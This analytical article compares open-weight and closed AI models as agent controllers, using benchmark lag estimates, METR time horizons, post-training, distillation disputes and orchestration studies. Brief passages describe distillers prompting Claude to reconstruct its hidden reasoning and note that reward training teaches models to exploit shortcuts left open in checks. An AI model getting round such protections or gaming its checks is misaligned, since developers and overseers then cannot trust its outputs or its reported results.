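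*How far behind are open models?* (2026), an analysis on the forum LessWrong by Håvard Tveit Ihle and others, is the most detailed study of the question. It measures lag on 17 separate benchmarks rather than on an overall index. Each benchmark has a series of thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and the lag at each threshold is the time between the first closed model passing it and the first open model doing so. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds in September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 passed the same ones in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. From about 110 such measurements, Ihle and colleagues estimated a current lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones.

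*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), by market analysts at SemiAnalysis, divides the history of language models into eras, each with its own tests, and measures how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each era. In the era of reasoning models, this took 8.5 months. In the present era of agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months. CAISI also paired GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2, using different tests.

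| Source | Date | Method | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | May 2026 | One rating from tests in five domains, some of them held out | About 8 months (DeepSeek V4 Pro) |
| CAISI | July 2026 | The same method with a changed set of tests | About 6 months (GLM-5.2, from release dates) |
| Epoch AI | January to about May 2026 | One rating from many benchmarks | 4 months on average |
| Ihle and colleagues | About May 2026 | Time between first closed and first open model at each threshold, 17 benchmarks | 4–6 months (public), 8–10 (private) |
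| scaling01 | July 2026 | Kimi K3 placed on two indexes | About 1.5 months, or 4.4–5.3 |
| Cloutier and colleagues | August 2026 | Time to match the first closed leaders in agent work | 4.8 and 6 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Trend lines fitted to time horizons | About 4.4 months |
| Raschka | December 3, 2026 | First closed model with the same index score | 93 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro), 177 days (Amazon Ergo) |

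Part of this spread comes from measuring different models at different times, but the estimates also disagree about whether the lag is shrinking or growing. Cloutier and colleagues found that open models caught up about twice as fast in each era, whereas Ihle and colleagues found that the lag was smallest around January 2025 and had grown since. Dborin's results suggest how both could be right. Open models have caught up quickly in coding, which is weighted heavily in tests of agents, and more slowly or not at all elsewhere. This is good news for a controller that writes software, provided that coding tests measure the work it will do.

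### Public and held-out tests

CAISI's results give some reason to doubt that public benchmarks show the full gap between open and closed models. SWE-bench Verified is a public benchmark of 489 real problems from 12 software projects. The model receives a project's code and a description of a fault, which it must repair. On PortBench, which CAISI built and has not published, the model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language, and its score is the share of hidden test cases the new version passes. GPT-5.5 beat DeepSeek V4 Pro by 7 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 34 on PortBench.

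The obvious explanation is that developers train towards public tests. They may fail to remove the test problems from their training data, or they may build practice tasks that closely resemble the benchmark, which Cloutier and colleagues consider easy to do. Either would raise the public score without an equal gain on new work. The rest of CAISI's results, however, make the comparison less clear:

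| Model | Weights | SWE-bench Verified | PortBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | 90 | 80 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 87 | 61 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 81 | 78 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 79 | 60 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 75 | 42 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | 74 | 44 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Closed | 73 | 41 |

The closed GPT-5.4 mini scores almost the same as the two open models on both tests. Opus 4.8 leads DeepSeek V4 Pro by 13 points on the public test and by a similar 17 points on the held-out one. GPT-5.5 scores six points lower than Opus 4.8 on the public test, which covers repairing faults, but 17 points higher on the held-out test, which covers rewriting programs, so the two tests seem to measure partly different skills. GPT-5.5's lead over DeepSeek is therefore 7 points on one test and 34 on the other partly because of GPT-5.5's own mix of skills.

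Open models can lag far behind even on public tests. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, a public collection of difficult hacking puzzles, GPT-5.5 scored 71% and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about 32%, a figure CAISI estimated from a subset of the puzzles. CAISI built the benchmark, and DeepSeek did not report a score on it. The measured gap may depend more on whether developers target a test than on whether they could have seen it.

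Ihle and colleagues provide better evidence for training towards tests, because the difference they found between public and private benchmarks does not depend on one pair of models. But their private benchmarks also test different kinds of task. All three that they class as reasoning tests are private, for example, so they could not tell whether open models were worse at reasoning or just at unfamiliar tasks. Some private tests were also less secret than others. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to most of its problems, and the ARC-AGI puzzles pass through the closed developers' servers during testing. Both would favour closed models and exaggerate the lag.

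DeepSeek and Z.ai both placed their models closer to the leaders than CAISI did. Z.ai described GLM-5.2 as falling between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, whereas CAISI found it far below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Buyers have good reason to discount a developer's claim of parity until someone else reproduces it on tasks the developer did not choose, but it is harder to say by how much. Ihle and colleagues' figures would suggest nearly doubling the lag, and they speculate that the lag on real work is larger still, because developers train on the kinds of task that are easy to score. This fits the experience of Cloutier and colleagues, who prefer Claude Fable 5 for their daily work although Kimi K3 may score higher on their own composite. They attribute that preference partly to Anthropic's better tools.

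### Hosting, scaffolds and token budgets

Poor hosting can also lower an open-weight model's score. Testers have to host the model themselves or pay another company to do so. A host may make software mistakes or store the parameters at lower precision to save memory. Ihle and colleagues point out that this problem especially affects testers with private tasks, who avoid sending them to the Chinese developers and use other hosts that promise not to keep the data. Faulty hosting would therefore widen the measured lag most on private tests, where the lag appears largest.

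A faulty setup is unlikely to explain CAISI's results. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 on machines it rented, with the developers' recommended settings. For GLM-5.2 it used a lower-precision version, apparently the one Z.ai serves to customers. It checked the setup by reproducing DeepSeek's published score on a science test, and Z.ai's on the same test and a mathematics test. These checks used short-answer questions, so they could have missed a fault that appears only after many tool calls.

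Prompts also affect scores. CAISI ran the mathematics tests with a prompt from Z.ai that asked for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level. Scores were 5–10% lower without it, which is more than the difference between most of the leading models on those tests.

For agent tasks, CAISI ran every model in the same ReAct scaffold with a fixed budget of tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. The budget was one million tokens for a PortBench task and half a million for a SWE-bench task. An output token counted in full, a new input token counted as 0.23, and each token the model read, including those it reread, added 0.02. This is a fair way to compare controllers at equal effort, but it penalises a model that needs more text to reach the same result. scaling01 reports that Kimi K3 reasons less efficiently than American models. Such a model might score higher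 with a larger budget, at a higher cost.

A shared scaffold may also suit some models better than others. CAISI notes that its SWE-bench scores tend to be lower than other testers' scores, probably because of differences in prompt, scaffold and budget. In the experiments by Oota and colleagues, changing the scaffold raised another DeepSeek model's success on software repairs by 8 points. That is more than the 7-point gap between DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Verified, but much less than the gap on PortBench.

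A last detail of CAISI's setup favours the closed models. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2's abilities, it ran Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their providers' filters switched off, to measure their full ability. Customers get these models with the filters on, so they may find them less capable on tasks the filters block.

### Looking back and looking forward

All the lags above measure how long ago a closed model was as good as the best open model. The time open models will take to match today's best closed model has to be forecast. It is usually longer, because today's best closed model is ahead of the one that open models have just matched.

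Raschka's dates show the difference. Claude Fable 5 came out on June 9, 2026. The first open model known from these dates to have passed it on the Progress Index was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on November 4. Users of open models had therefore waited up to 148 days for something better than Fable 5. Yet the backward-looking lag on November 4 was only 64 days, because Kimi K3.1 Pro also matched the newer Fable 5.1.

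A backward-looking lag also grows by a day every day until a new open model appears, and then it drops at once. Amazon's Ergo had a lag of 175 days at release and 177 days two days later. A developer can shorten the measured lag by publishing weights sooner, without improving the model. Moonshot's delay in publishing the weights accounted for some of Kimi K3.1 Pro's 64-day lag.

Closed developers also hold models back, so open models lag months further behind what the leading laboratories have in-house than public release dates suggest. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview by February 24, 2026, six weeks before its official launch on April 7. The public got Fable 5, which scaling01 estimates is similarly capable, in June. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Fable 5 was released about 114 days after its training ended, assuming that training finished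 in mid-February. They add that such delays are not new, since GPT-4 was released 218 days after it finished training. The extra lag makes little difference to someone choosing between two controllers today, who can use only released models.

In July, scaling01 extended the trend lines to predict when Chinese models would match Mythos Preview on Epoch's index. The line for all Chinese frontier models gave a date of March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview's launch, and the line for Moonshot's models alone gave December 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro passed Fable 5, which is comparable to Mythos Preview, in November. That was earlier than either predicted date, but on a different index. Such forecasts depend heavily on which developer's progress the forecaster extends and which index they use.

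### Time horizons

None of these lags tells a buyer what the better model can do that the other cannot. METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, uses a scale with a more practical meaning. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, its researchers pay skilled people to do more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cyber security. They take the time that successful people needed as the length of each task. An agent then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve to its success rate:

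P(success) = σ(β × log₂(H / t))

In this formula, t is how long the task takes a person, H is the time horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The formula resembles CAISI's, but uses the logarithm of human working time instead of difficulty. When t equals H, the model succeeds half the time, so an agent with an 8-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person eight hours. The agent usually finishes much faster than the person. An 8-hour horizon does not mean that the agent can do a day's work in any job, because METR's tasks come with complete instructions and a clear measure of success, and the people who did them had little background knowledge of the project, like new employees.

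METR has measured few open-weight models. In June 2025 it tested six from DeepSeek and Qwen and concluded that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models were about as capable as the leading models of late 2024. The table gives some of those results, along with the closed models METR listed beside them. It also includes Kimi K2 Thinking, which METR added to its records in November 2025 and whose METR figures appear in a reader's comment on the analysis by Ihle and colleagues.

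| Model | Weights | Released | 50% horizon (minutes) | 80% horizon (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Closed | June 2024 | 18 | 3 |
| o1 | Closed | December 2024 | 39 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Open | December 2024 | 18 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Open | January 2025 | 27 | 4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Closed | February 2025 | 54 | 15 |
| o3 | Closed | April 2025 | 92 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | Open | May 2025 | 31 | 4 |
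| Kimi K2 Thinking | Open | November 2025 | 58 | 15 |

Kimi K2 Thinking roughly matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a closed model released more than eight months earlier. But Kimi scored 58 minutes and Claude 54, so if a match requires an equal or higher score, the first closed models to match Kimi came out in April 2025, and the lag was under seven months. CAISI also tested Kimi K2 Thinking and called it the most capable Chinese model at its release, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1.

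Small differences in score can change the lag even more. DeepSeek-V3 had a horizon of 18.5 minutes and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had one of 18.2, though both estimates are far less precise than the decimals suggest. Because V3 scored 0.3 minutes higher, its lag under a strict rule is measured against the next closed model, o1-preview, and comes to three and a half months. If V3 had scored 0.3 minutes lower, the lag would have been over six months.

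o3's horizon was three times as long as DeepSeek-R1-0528's at 50% reliability and more than five times as long at 80%, although both figures are very uncertain. The 80% horizon may be the better guide, because a controller that works without supervision usually has to succeed much more than half the time. METR warned that a better scaffold might have improved the six models' results considerably. It had spent only about one working day adapting its scaffold to each of them, less than it spent on some earlier models.

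These figures are old. METR's log of updates up to May 2026 lists no open-weight model after Kimi K2 Thinking, so it omits GLM-5.2 and the Kimi K3 models, the open models that a buyer in late 2026 would consider. According to *louismegatron's shortform*, METR's results on its newer set of tasks included no Chinese models. METR says that it has limited capacity and that, before testing an open model, it has to find a host that runs the model correctly and keeps none of the data.

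### What a lag means for long tasks

Mozilla estimated a lag of about 4.4 months by fitting trend lines to METR's data, using what it calls a simplified reproduction of METR's method. METR has measured few open models, so the trend line for them probably depends heavily on old ones. Epoch's similar estimate of four months gives Mozilla's result some support.

If time horizons double every D months, a lag of L months means that the closed model's horizon is longer by a factor of

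2^(L / D)

Mozilla found that closed models' horizons doubled every 5.5 months, so open models' lag of 4.4 months meant that closed models' horizons were 2^(4.4/5.5) = 1.74 times as long. More recently, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the same lag means that closed models' horizons are 2^(4.4/3.6) = 2.33 times as long.

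| Lag | Horizons double every 5.5 months | Horizons double every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.5 times as long | 1.8 times as long |
| 4.4 months | 1.7 times | 2.3 times |
| 8 months | 2.7 times | 4.7 times |

A constant lag in months therefore becomes a larger difference in ability when progress speeds up. Mozilla gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours. Dividing that by 1.74 puts an open model 4.4 months behind at about seven hours. Kinniment and colleagues found that the best public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. Dividing that by 2.33 would put the open model at about 11.6 hours.

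On METR's curve, success falls much more gradually with task length than Mozilla suggests. Mozilla writes that either model does the job below eight hours and neither does beyond twelve, which leaves only a narrow band where the choice of model matters. o3's horizons of 92 minutes at 50% success and 20 minutes at 80% give a slope of β = 0.64. If newer models have a similar slope, a closed model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours completes 91% of one-hour tasks and 59% of eight-hour tasks, while an open model with a 7-hour horizon completes 86% and 47%. The closed model is somewhat better at every length, but neither is reliable enough to leave unchecked, even on tasks well below its horizon.

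Mozilla also found that open models' horizons were doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But a later estimate by Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time for the leading models at 3.6 months, and at that rate open models would slowly fall further behind in task length. Whether open models are catching up therefore depends on which estimate of closed models' progress one uses.

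Time horizons are imprecise measurements. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated them to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could make all the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. The ratio between an open and a closed model's horizons should be more reliable than either horizon, because both models attempt the same tasks and such an error would affect both. METR warned in May 2026 that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with its task set at that time.

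Equal ratios between time horizons may not mean equal differences in ability, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used the results of 26 models on 228 tasks to estimate how difficulty for an AI rises with human working time. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The early DeepSeek models had horizons near the top of the flat stretch, where a small gain in ability can lengthen the horizon a lot. On tasks of several hours, which now separate the leading open and closed models, a twofold difference in horizon represents a larger gap in ability.

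Some evidence from cyber security, where tasks vary widely in length, suggests that open models lag further behind on long tasks. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that the UK's AI Security Institute put the lag at four to seven months and found it larger on complete hacking operations than on narrow tasks. Barry gives a similar overall figure in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

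Running the weaker model twice closes less of the gap than it would if attempts were independent. If a model succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so a second attempt raises 50% to 75%. louismegatron used this formula to argue that Chinese models could match the leading American ones on METR's tasks by trying twice. But METR's results for GPT-5 show that attempts are far from independent. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks near its horizon, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on that last third, a second attempt would raise its overall success from 50% to only 58%. A person or a test would also have to recognise which attempt had worked.

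## How training and mixed systems narrow the gap

Someone who downloads an open-weight model can make it a better controller than the version its developer published. They can train it further by rewarding its successes or having it imitate a stronger model. Without changing its weights, they can also give it stronger workers or let it attempt each task several times.

### Reward on long tasks

The first pass of training, over a huge body of text, produces a base model. According to *GLM-5* (2026), a technical report from Z.ai, this pass covered 27 trillion tokens for the GLM-5 family. A later stage lengthened the context window from 4,000 to 200,000 tokens, using long records of agent tasks. A base model has therefore learned from many written plans but has not learned from its own mistakes.

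The model makes those mistakes during post-training. The developer builds an environment with a task, some tools and a program that checks the final result. Suppose the task is to repair software and the check is a set of tests. The model attempts the repair eight times, choosing each action as it would in real use, and each attempt earns 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the actions in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. Nobody tells the model which plan was good, but if attempts that open the error log before changing any code pass more often, it learns to open the log first. It can learn to split up a task, test halfway and give up on a bad approach in the same way.

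The method's weakness is that one reward has to cover hundreds of decisions. If an attempt fails, the method penalizes even a sensible first step. These errors average out over enough attempts, but that is harder to achieve on long tasks, which have more decisions per reward and take more computation per attempt. Tasks that are too hard or too easy are useless for training, because the algorithm has nothing to compare when all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed.

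GLM-5.3 shows how much this kind of training can add. TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026) reported the launch in August, about two months after GLM-5.2, with the weights to follow two weeks later. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, states that both versions have the same base model and that every gain came from post-training. On Terminal-Bench 3.0, a test of long command-line tasks, GLM-5.2 scored 4.6 and GLM-5.3 scored 28.3. The best model in Z.ai's comparison scored 34.6.

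| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command line) | 81.0 | 88.2 | 88.0 | 88.8 |
| DeepSWE (software) | 46.2 | 66.9 | 69.7 | 72.7 |
| AutomationBench (automating work) | 26.2 | 48.2 | 46.2 | 45.8 |
| Toolathlon Verified (tool use) | 59.9 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 74.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 54.7 | 62.5 | 63.9 | 64.5 |

GLM-5.3 improved on GLM-5.2 much more on Terminal-Bench 3.0 than on the older, easier version 2.1. Its odds of success were about eight times GLM-5.2's on version 3.0, but less than twice as high on version 2.1. The limited room to improve on version 2.1 doesn't fully explain this difference. Each task in version 3.0 allowed up to 600 turns and ten hours of work, which is roughly where practice on long tasks ought to help most.

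Z.ai ran most of these tests itself, using Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold, for both versions of Terminal-Bench. But the Toolathlon scores came from the benchmark's official evaluation service, and Artificial Analysis found a large gain on its own test of professional work, where GLM-5.3's rating rose from 1508 to 1769 and passed Fable 5's 1743. So at least some of the improvement holds up in tests Z.ai didn't run. It is harder to say how far it extends to tasks unlike the public benchmarks. Many companies buy training data for whichever benchmarks they are behind on, according to *GLM-5.3* (2026), an article in the language model newsletter Interconnects.

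Z.ai says it trained the model with more environments, more varied tasks and more computing power. Constellation Research, a technology analyst firm, quotes the company as saying it moved from coding exercises towards "real units of expert work". In one example from Baseten, which hosts the model, the model is given a computing cluster, storage and documentation, and has to find what is slowing down a training run and speed it up without introducing errors. AI agents built many of these environments from patterns in real work, which helps explain how Z.ai could add so many so quickly.

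The checks have to be hard to cheat, because training rewards whatever passes them. In its benchmark runs, Z.ai blocked most internet addresses on some tests, removed the project history on one, and used a second model to look for forbidden shortcuts on others. If a training environment left such shortcuts open, the model would learn to use them.

### What distillation can and cannot copy

Distillation trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. If those outputs are complete records of agent tasks, the weaker model learns how the stronger one divided the work, which tools it called and what it did when a call failed. Distillation is much cheaper than finding good behaviour by trial and reward, and developers routinely use it to make small versions of their own models.

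A controller trained by imitation learns only from records of situations that the stronger model got into. The weaker model makes different mistakes and ends up in situations that the records do not cover, where it has no example to follow. Training by reward on the weaker model's own attempts covers those situations, so a developer who distils first still has reason to train by reward afterwards.

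Developers of closed models also often hide a model's full reasoning, which would be useful to anyone trying to copy it. OpenAI, for example, sends the reasoning to Codex as encrypted text. But the hiding is imperfect. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes DeepSeek prompting Claude to reconstruct, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer. Interconnects mentions a recent paper with simple methods for extracting such reasoning, and raises the question of why American developers have been slow to block them.

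Closed services also filter some outputs, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this is why Kimi K3 did well on general tests but scored only 32.2% on a test of exploiting software flaws, compared with 76.2% for the leading American models. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests of this kind, so a set of copied answers would contain few responses to them. The explanation is plausible, but the result would look the same if Moonshot had trained little on such work. GLM-5.3's exploitation scores more than doubled in post-training, so a developer can evidently gain an ability that closed services try to block.

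### The evidence that Chinese developers distilled closed models

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of exchanging more than 16 million messages with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax's prompts focused on coding agents, tool use and orchestration, and Moonshot's focused on tool use and reasoning in agents. These are all skills that an agent controller needs. Anthropic identified the companies from internet addresses and details of the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also reports that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

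OpenAI and Google reported attacks in the same month, and Google described an attack that used 100,000 queries, according to Lawfare. In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cyber security agency CISA issued a joint warning. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) lists the six companies they named: Z.ai, DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba and StepFun. Two days later, Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reported that Anthropic had now disrupted campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories and had linked the largest campaign to Alibaba. Anthropic's own report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers activity from December 2025 to August 2026.

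None of the three companies accused in February had responded when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. In July, a Moonshot employee responded sarcastically after the White House adviser Michael Kratsios accused the company of distilling Claude Fable 5 to make Kimi K3. The employee said that Fable had gone public on July 1 and K3 on July 15, so Moonshot must have trained a new frontier model in 15 days (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, South China Morning Post).

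Despite the joke, the timing does not rule out distillation. Nobody could train a model of K3's size from scratch in 15 days, but distillation can come late, during post-training, and Anthropic's account of MiniMax shows how quickly a developer can turn to a new source. Moonshot could also have used earlier Claude models. Raschka dated Fable 5's release to June 9, which would make the interval 36 days. Other critics quoted by Shen pointed out that nobody had published evidence for the accusation and that a model's outputs are not under copyright. The copyright point concerns whether distillation is theft, not whether it made K3 better.

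### How much of the catching up distillation explains

Anthropic wrote in February that the Chinese companies' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. The three US agencies went further, calling distillation the "critical core" of the companies' strategy, as quoted in SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Just Security, a legal and policy journal, wrote more mildly that the efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone".

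Interconnects disagrees that distillation is the major factor. It argues that nobody can distil a training environment, the machinery to run thousands of them or the method of mixing them. It suggests the lag is small partly because Z.ai probably releases a model days after finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months, and because Chinese developers reportedly buy environments from the same American data companies that supply their rivals. Another explanation is that GLM-5.3 handles only text and probably has a narrower range of skills than Fable 5.

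The scale of the copying is consistent with either view. If each exchange averaged 1,000 tokens, Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges would total 3.4 billion tokens, or about 0.01% of the text in GLM-5's first pass. That is too little to replace a base model's pretraining, but it would be a very large set of examples for post-training. Anthropic counted the exchanges but did not measure how much they improved any model.

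The argument about environments is also weaker than it looks. According to Anthropic, distillers use Claude to write tens of thousands of training tasks as well as to supply answers. Anthropic also says DeepSeek had Claude grade work against a list of criteria, which is what the checker does in reward training. So even if all of GLM-5.3's gains came from post-training, as Z.ai states, closed models may have helped. To find out how much such help matters, a developer would have to post-train the same base model with and without it.

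Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports Kratsios's argument, made in April, that abilities built on distillation may not last as American companies get better at detecting and blocking it. If he is right, the lag should have grown after Anthropic announced new defences in February, and it does not seem to have done so. But Anthropic was accusing more companies in September than in February, so the defences may not have worked. There is strong evidence that distillation took place on a large scale, but only weak evidence that its share of the progress was large or that it was small, so a buyer should be wary of anyone who puts a number on it.

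### ToolOrchestra, a small controller with strong workers

Both kinds of training aim to make the controller more capable. In *ToolOrchestra*, Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia and the University of Hong Kong tried using a less capable controller. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with only 8 billion parameters, to decide which stronger model or tool should handle each part of a problem.

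The researchers first simply asked models to do this. On 300 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, they told a controller to get the best results at the lowest cost. It could call GPT-5, the cheaper GPT-5-mini and two open models. Untrained Qwen3-8B sent 73% of the work to GPT-5, whatever the question, which wasted money. GPT-5, acting as controller, sent 98% to itself or GPT-5-mini, mostly to GPT-5-mini, and this bias lowered its accuracy. It answered 35.1% of the exam correctly with only a search engine and a code interpreter, but 21.2% when it could also call other models.

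The trained model, Orchestrator-8B, works in an ordinary agent loop of up to 50 turns. Other language models appear in its list of tools just as the search engine does, each with a short description of its strengths. To write these descriptions, Su and colleagues had each model attempt ten tasks and had another model summarise the results.

The reward has three aims, which are to solve the task, to save money and time, and to respect the user's preferences among tools. For each attempt, the training program makes a list, M, containing the number of calls to every tool, whether the attempt solved the task, the cost and the time taken, with cost and time counted as negative. It rescales each item to run from 0 for the lowest value in the group of attempts to 1 for the highest. Another list, P, holds the user's weights for the same items, also between 0 and 1. The reward is then

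R = P · M if the attempt solved the task, and 0 otherwise

where P · M means multiplying each item by its weight and adding up the results. A user with confidential files, for example, could put the weight on local search and on models that run on the company's own machines. No amount of cheapness or obedience earns anything if the answer is wrong.

Training uses group relative policy optimisation, which judges each attempt against others at the same task:

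A = (R − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

For example, a user might make four attempts at one task, giving a weight of 1 to solving it, 0.5 to cost and 0 to everything else.

| Attempt | Solved | Cost | Rescaled cost | R | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 5 cents | 1 | 1.5 | 0.90 |
| 2 | Yes | 10 cents | 0.75 | 1.375 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Yes | 25 cents | 0 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 4 | No | 5 cents | 1 | 0 | −1.65 |

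The third attempt was correct but used a lot of resources, so training hardly reinforces it. The model learns to avoid what it did in the failed attempt and do more of what it did in the two successes that used few resources. Because the formula compares attempts with one another, it needs no separate estimate of the task's difficulty. There is little to learn when all the rewards are nearly equal, so the team discarded groups whose rewards had a standard deviation below 0.1.

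The update then maximises the average of

min(r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where r is the probability of the attempt under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that produced it. The clip function holds r between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, so the model gains nothing from moving further than that in one update on the strength of a few lucky attempts.

Su and colleagues had language models invent about 4,000 training tasks in ten fields, such as finance and travel, each with its own database and tools. They removed tasks that models failed in all eight attempts, and they varied the available tools and prices so the controller could not learn one fixed routine. They trained the controller on these tasks and a public set of reasoning questions, using 16 Nvidia H100 processors.

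They tested the result on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), FRAMES and τ²-Bench. FRAMES questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and in τ²-Bench an agent handles customer service for airlines, shops and phone companies. Costs and times in the table are averages per question for HLE and FRAMES.

| Controller | Workers | HLE (%) | FRAMES (%) | τ²-Bench (%) | Cost (cents) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
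| Qwen3-8B, untrained | Basic tools | 4.7 | 26.5 | 40.7 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | Tools and models | 30.6 | 68.9 | 72.3 | 27.6 | 18.3 |
| GPT-5 | Basic tools | 35.1 | 74.0 | 77.7 | 30.2 | 19.8 |
| GPT-5 | Tools and models | 21.2 | 57.5 | 62.3 | 17.8 | 13.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Tools and models | 34.6 | 72.8 | 76.8 | 52.5 | 25.6 |
| Orchestrator-8B | Tools and models | 37.1 | 76.3 | 80.2 | 9.2 | 8.2 |

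Orchestrator-8B had the best score on all three tests, at less than a third of the cost of GPT-5 with basic tools. It also followed users' preferences better than the larger models did. But its lead over GPT-5 is small. OpenAI reports 84.2% for GPT-5 on τ²-Bench, which is higher than Orchestrator-8B's score, but Su and colleagues could not reproduce that figure and got 77.7%.

### How much the controller contributed

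In the table, Qwen3-8B scored 4.7% on HLE with basic tools. Access to stronger models raised its score to 30.6% before any training, and training added another 6.5 points. Access therefore accounts for about four-fifths of the gain on HLE, and for a similar share on the other two tests. Training had a larger effect on cost, which it cut by two-thirds.

The strong workers were mostly closed. Orchestrator-8B called GPT-5 in about 40% of its steps on τ²-Bench. Across the three tests, it averaged about eight calls per task, including 1.6 to GPT-5 and 1.7 to GPT-5-mini. When it hands GPT-5 a hard sub-problem, GPT-5 may well plan the solution too, and an outcome score doesn't distinguish that planning from the controller's.

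Su and colleagues also replaced the worker models with ones not used in Orchestrator-8B's training. The new set included Claude Opus 4.1 but not GPT-5. The score on FRAMES fell only slightly, to 73.8%, but HLE dropped from 37.1% to 22.0% and τ²-Bench from 80.2% to 48.8%, while the cost nearly quadrupled. Orchestrator-8B still beat every other controller, including GPT-5, when they had the same workers. So it had learned something general about delegation, but most of its headline score depended on having the right model to delegate to.

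*ToolOrchestra* therefore shows that a small open model can learn to use a large model efficiently. It doesn't show that a system made entirely of open models would match GPT-5, because every set of worker models in its main tests included closed ones. Its scores are also dated. GLM-5.3 reached 62.5% on HLE with tools and no stronger model to call, so anyone able to run a model of that size could use it alone, which is simpler.

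A later experiment separates the controller from the workers more clearly. In *E³-ORCH*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models to direct a team of workers. The controller proposes one milestone at a time, splits it into steps, and identifies which steps depend on others. It then assigns the steps to workers, runs independent ones in parallel, and uses the results to choose the next milestone. The table shows four of the seven tests. GAIA consists of questions that require web browsing and files, and ALFWorld is the text game of household tasks.

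| Controller | Workers | GAIA | HLE | ALFWorld | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E³-Orch, 3B | Qwen2.5-7B | 15.2 | 5.1 | 66.7 | 85.4 |
| E³-Orch, 7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 20.5 | 7.8 | 70.2 | 90.4 |
| E³-Orch, 7B | GPT-5-mini | 45.7 | 26.2 | 95.1 | 98.0 |
| None (GPT-5-mini in a ReAct loop) | – | 29.1 | 16.8 | 87.1 | 92.6 |

Moving from a 3-billion to a 7-billion-parameter controller added about five points on GAIA, while replacing the open workers with GPT-5-mini added 25. The controller still mattered, since GPT-5-mini scored nearly 17 points higher on GAIA when the controller directed it than when it worked alone in a loop. But the all-open team scored lower than GPT-5-mini alone on all four tests, and less than half as high on HLE. The open workers were small and rather old, so this result is weak evidence about a team built from GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.

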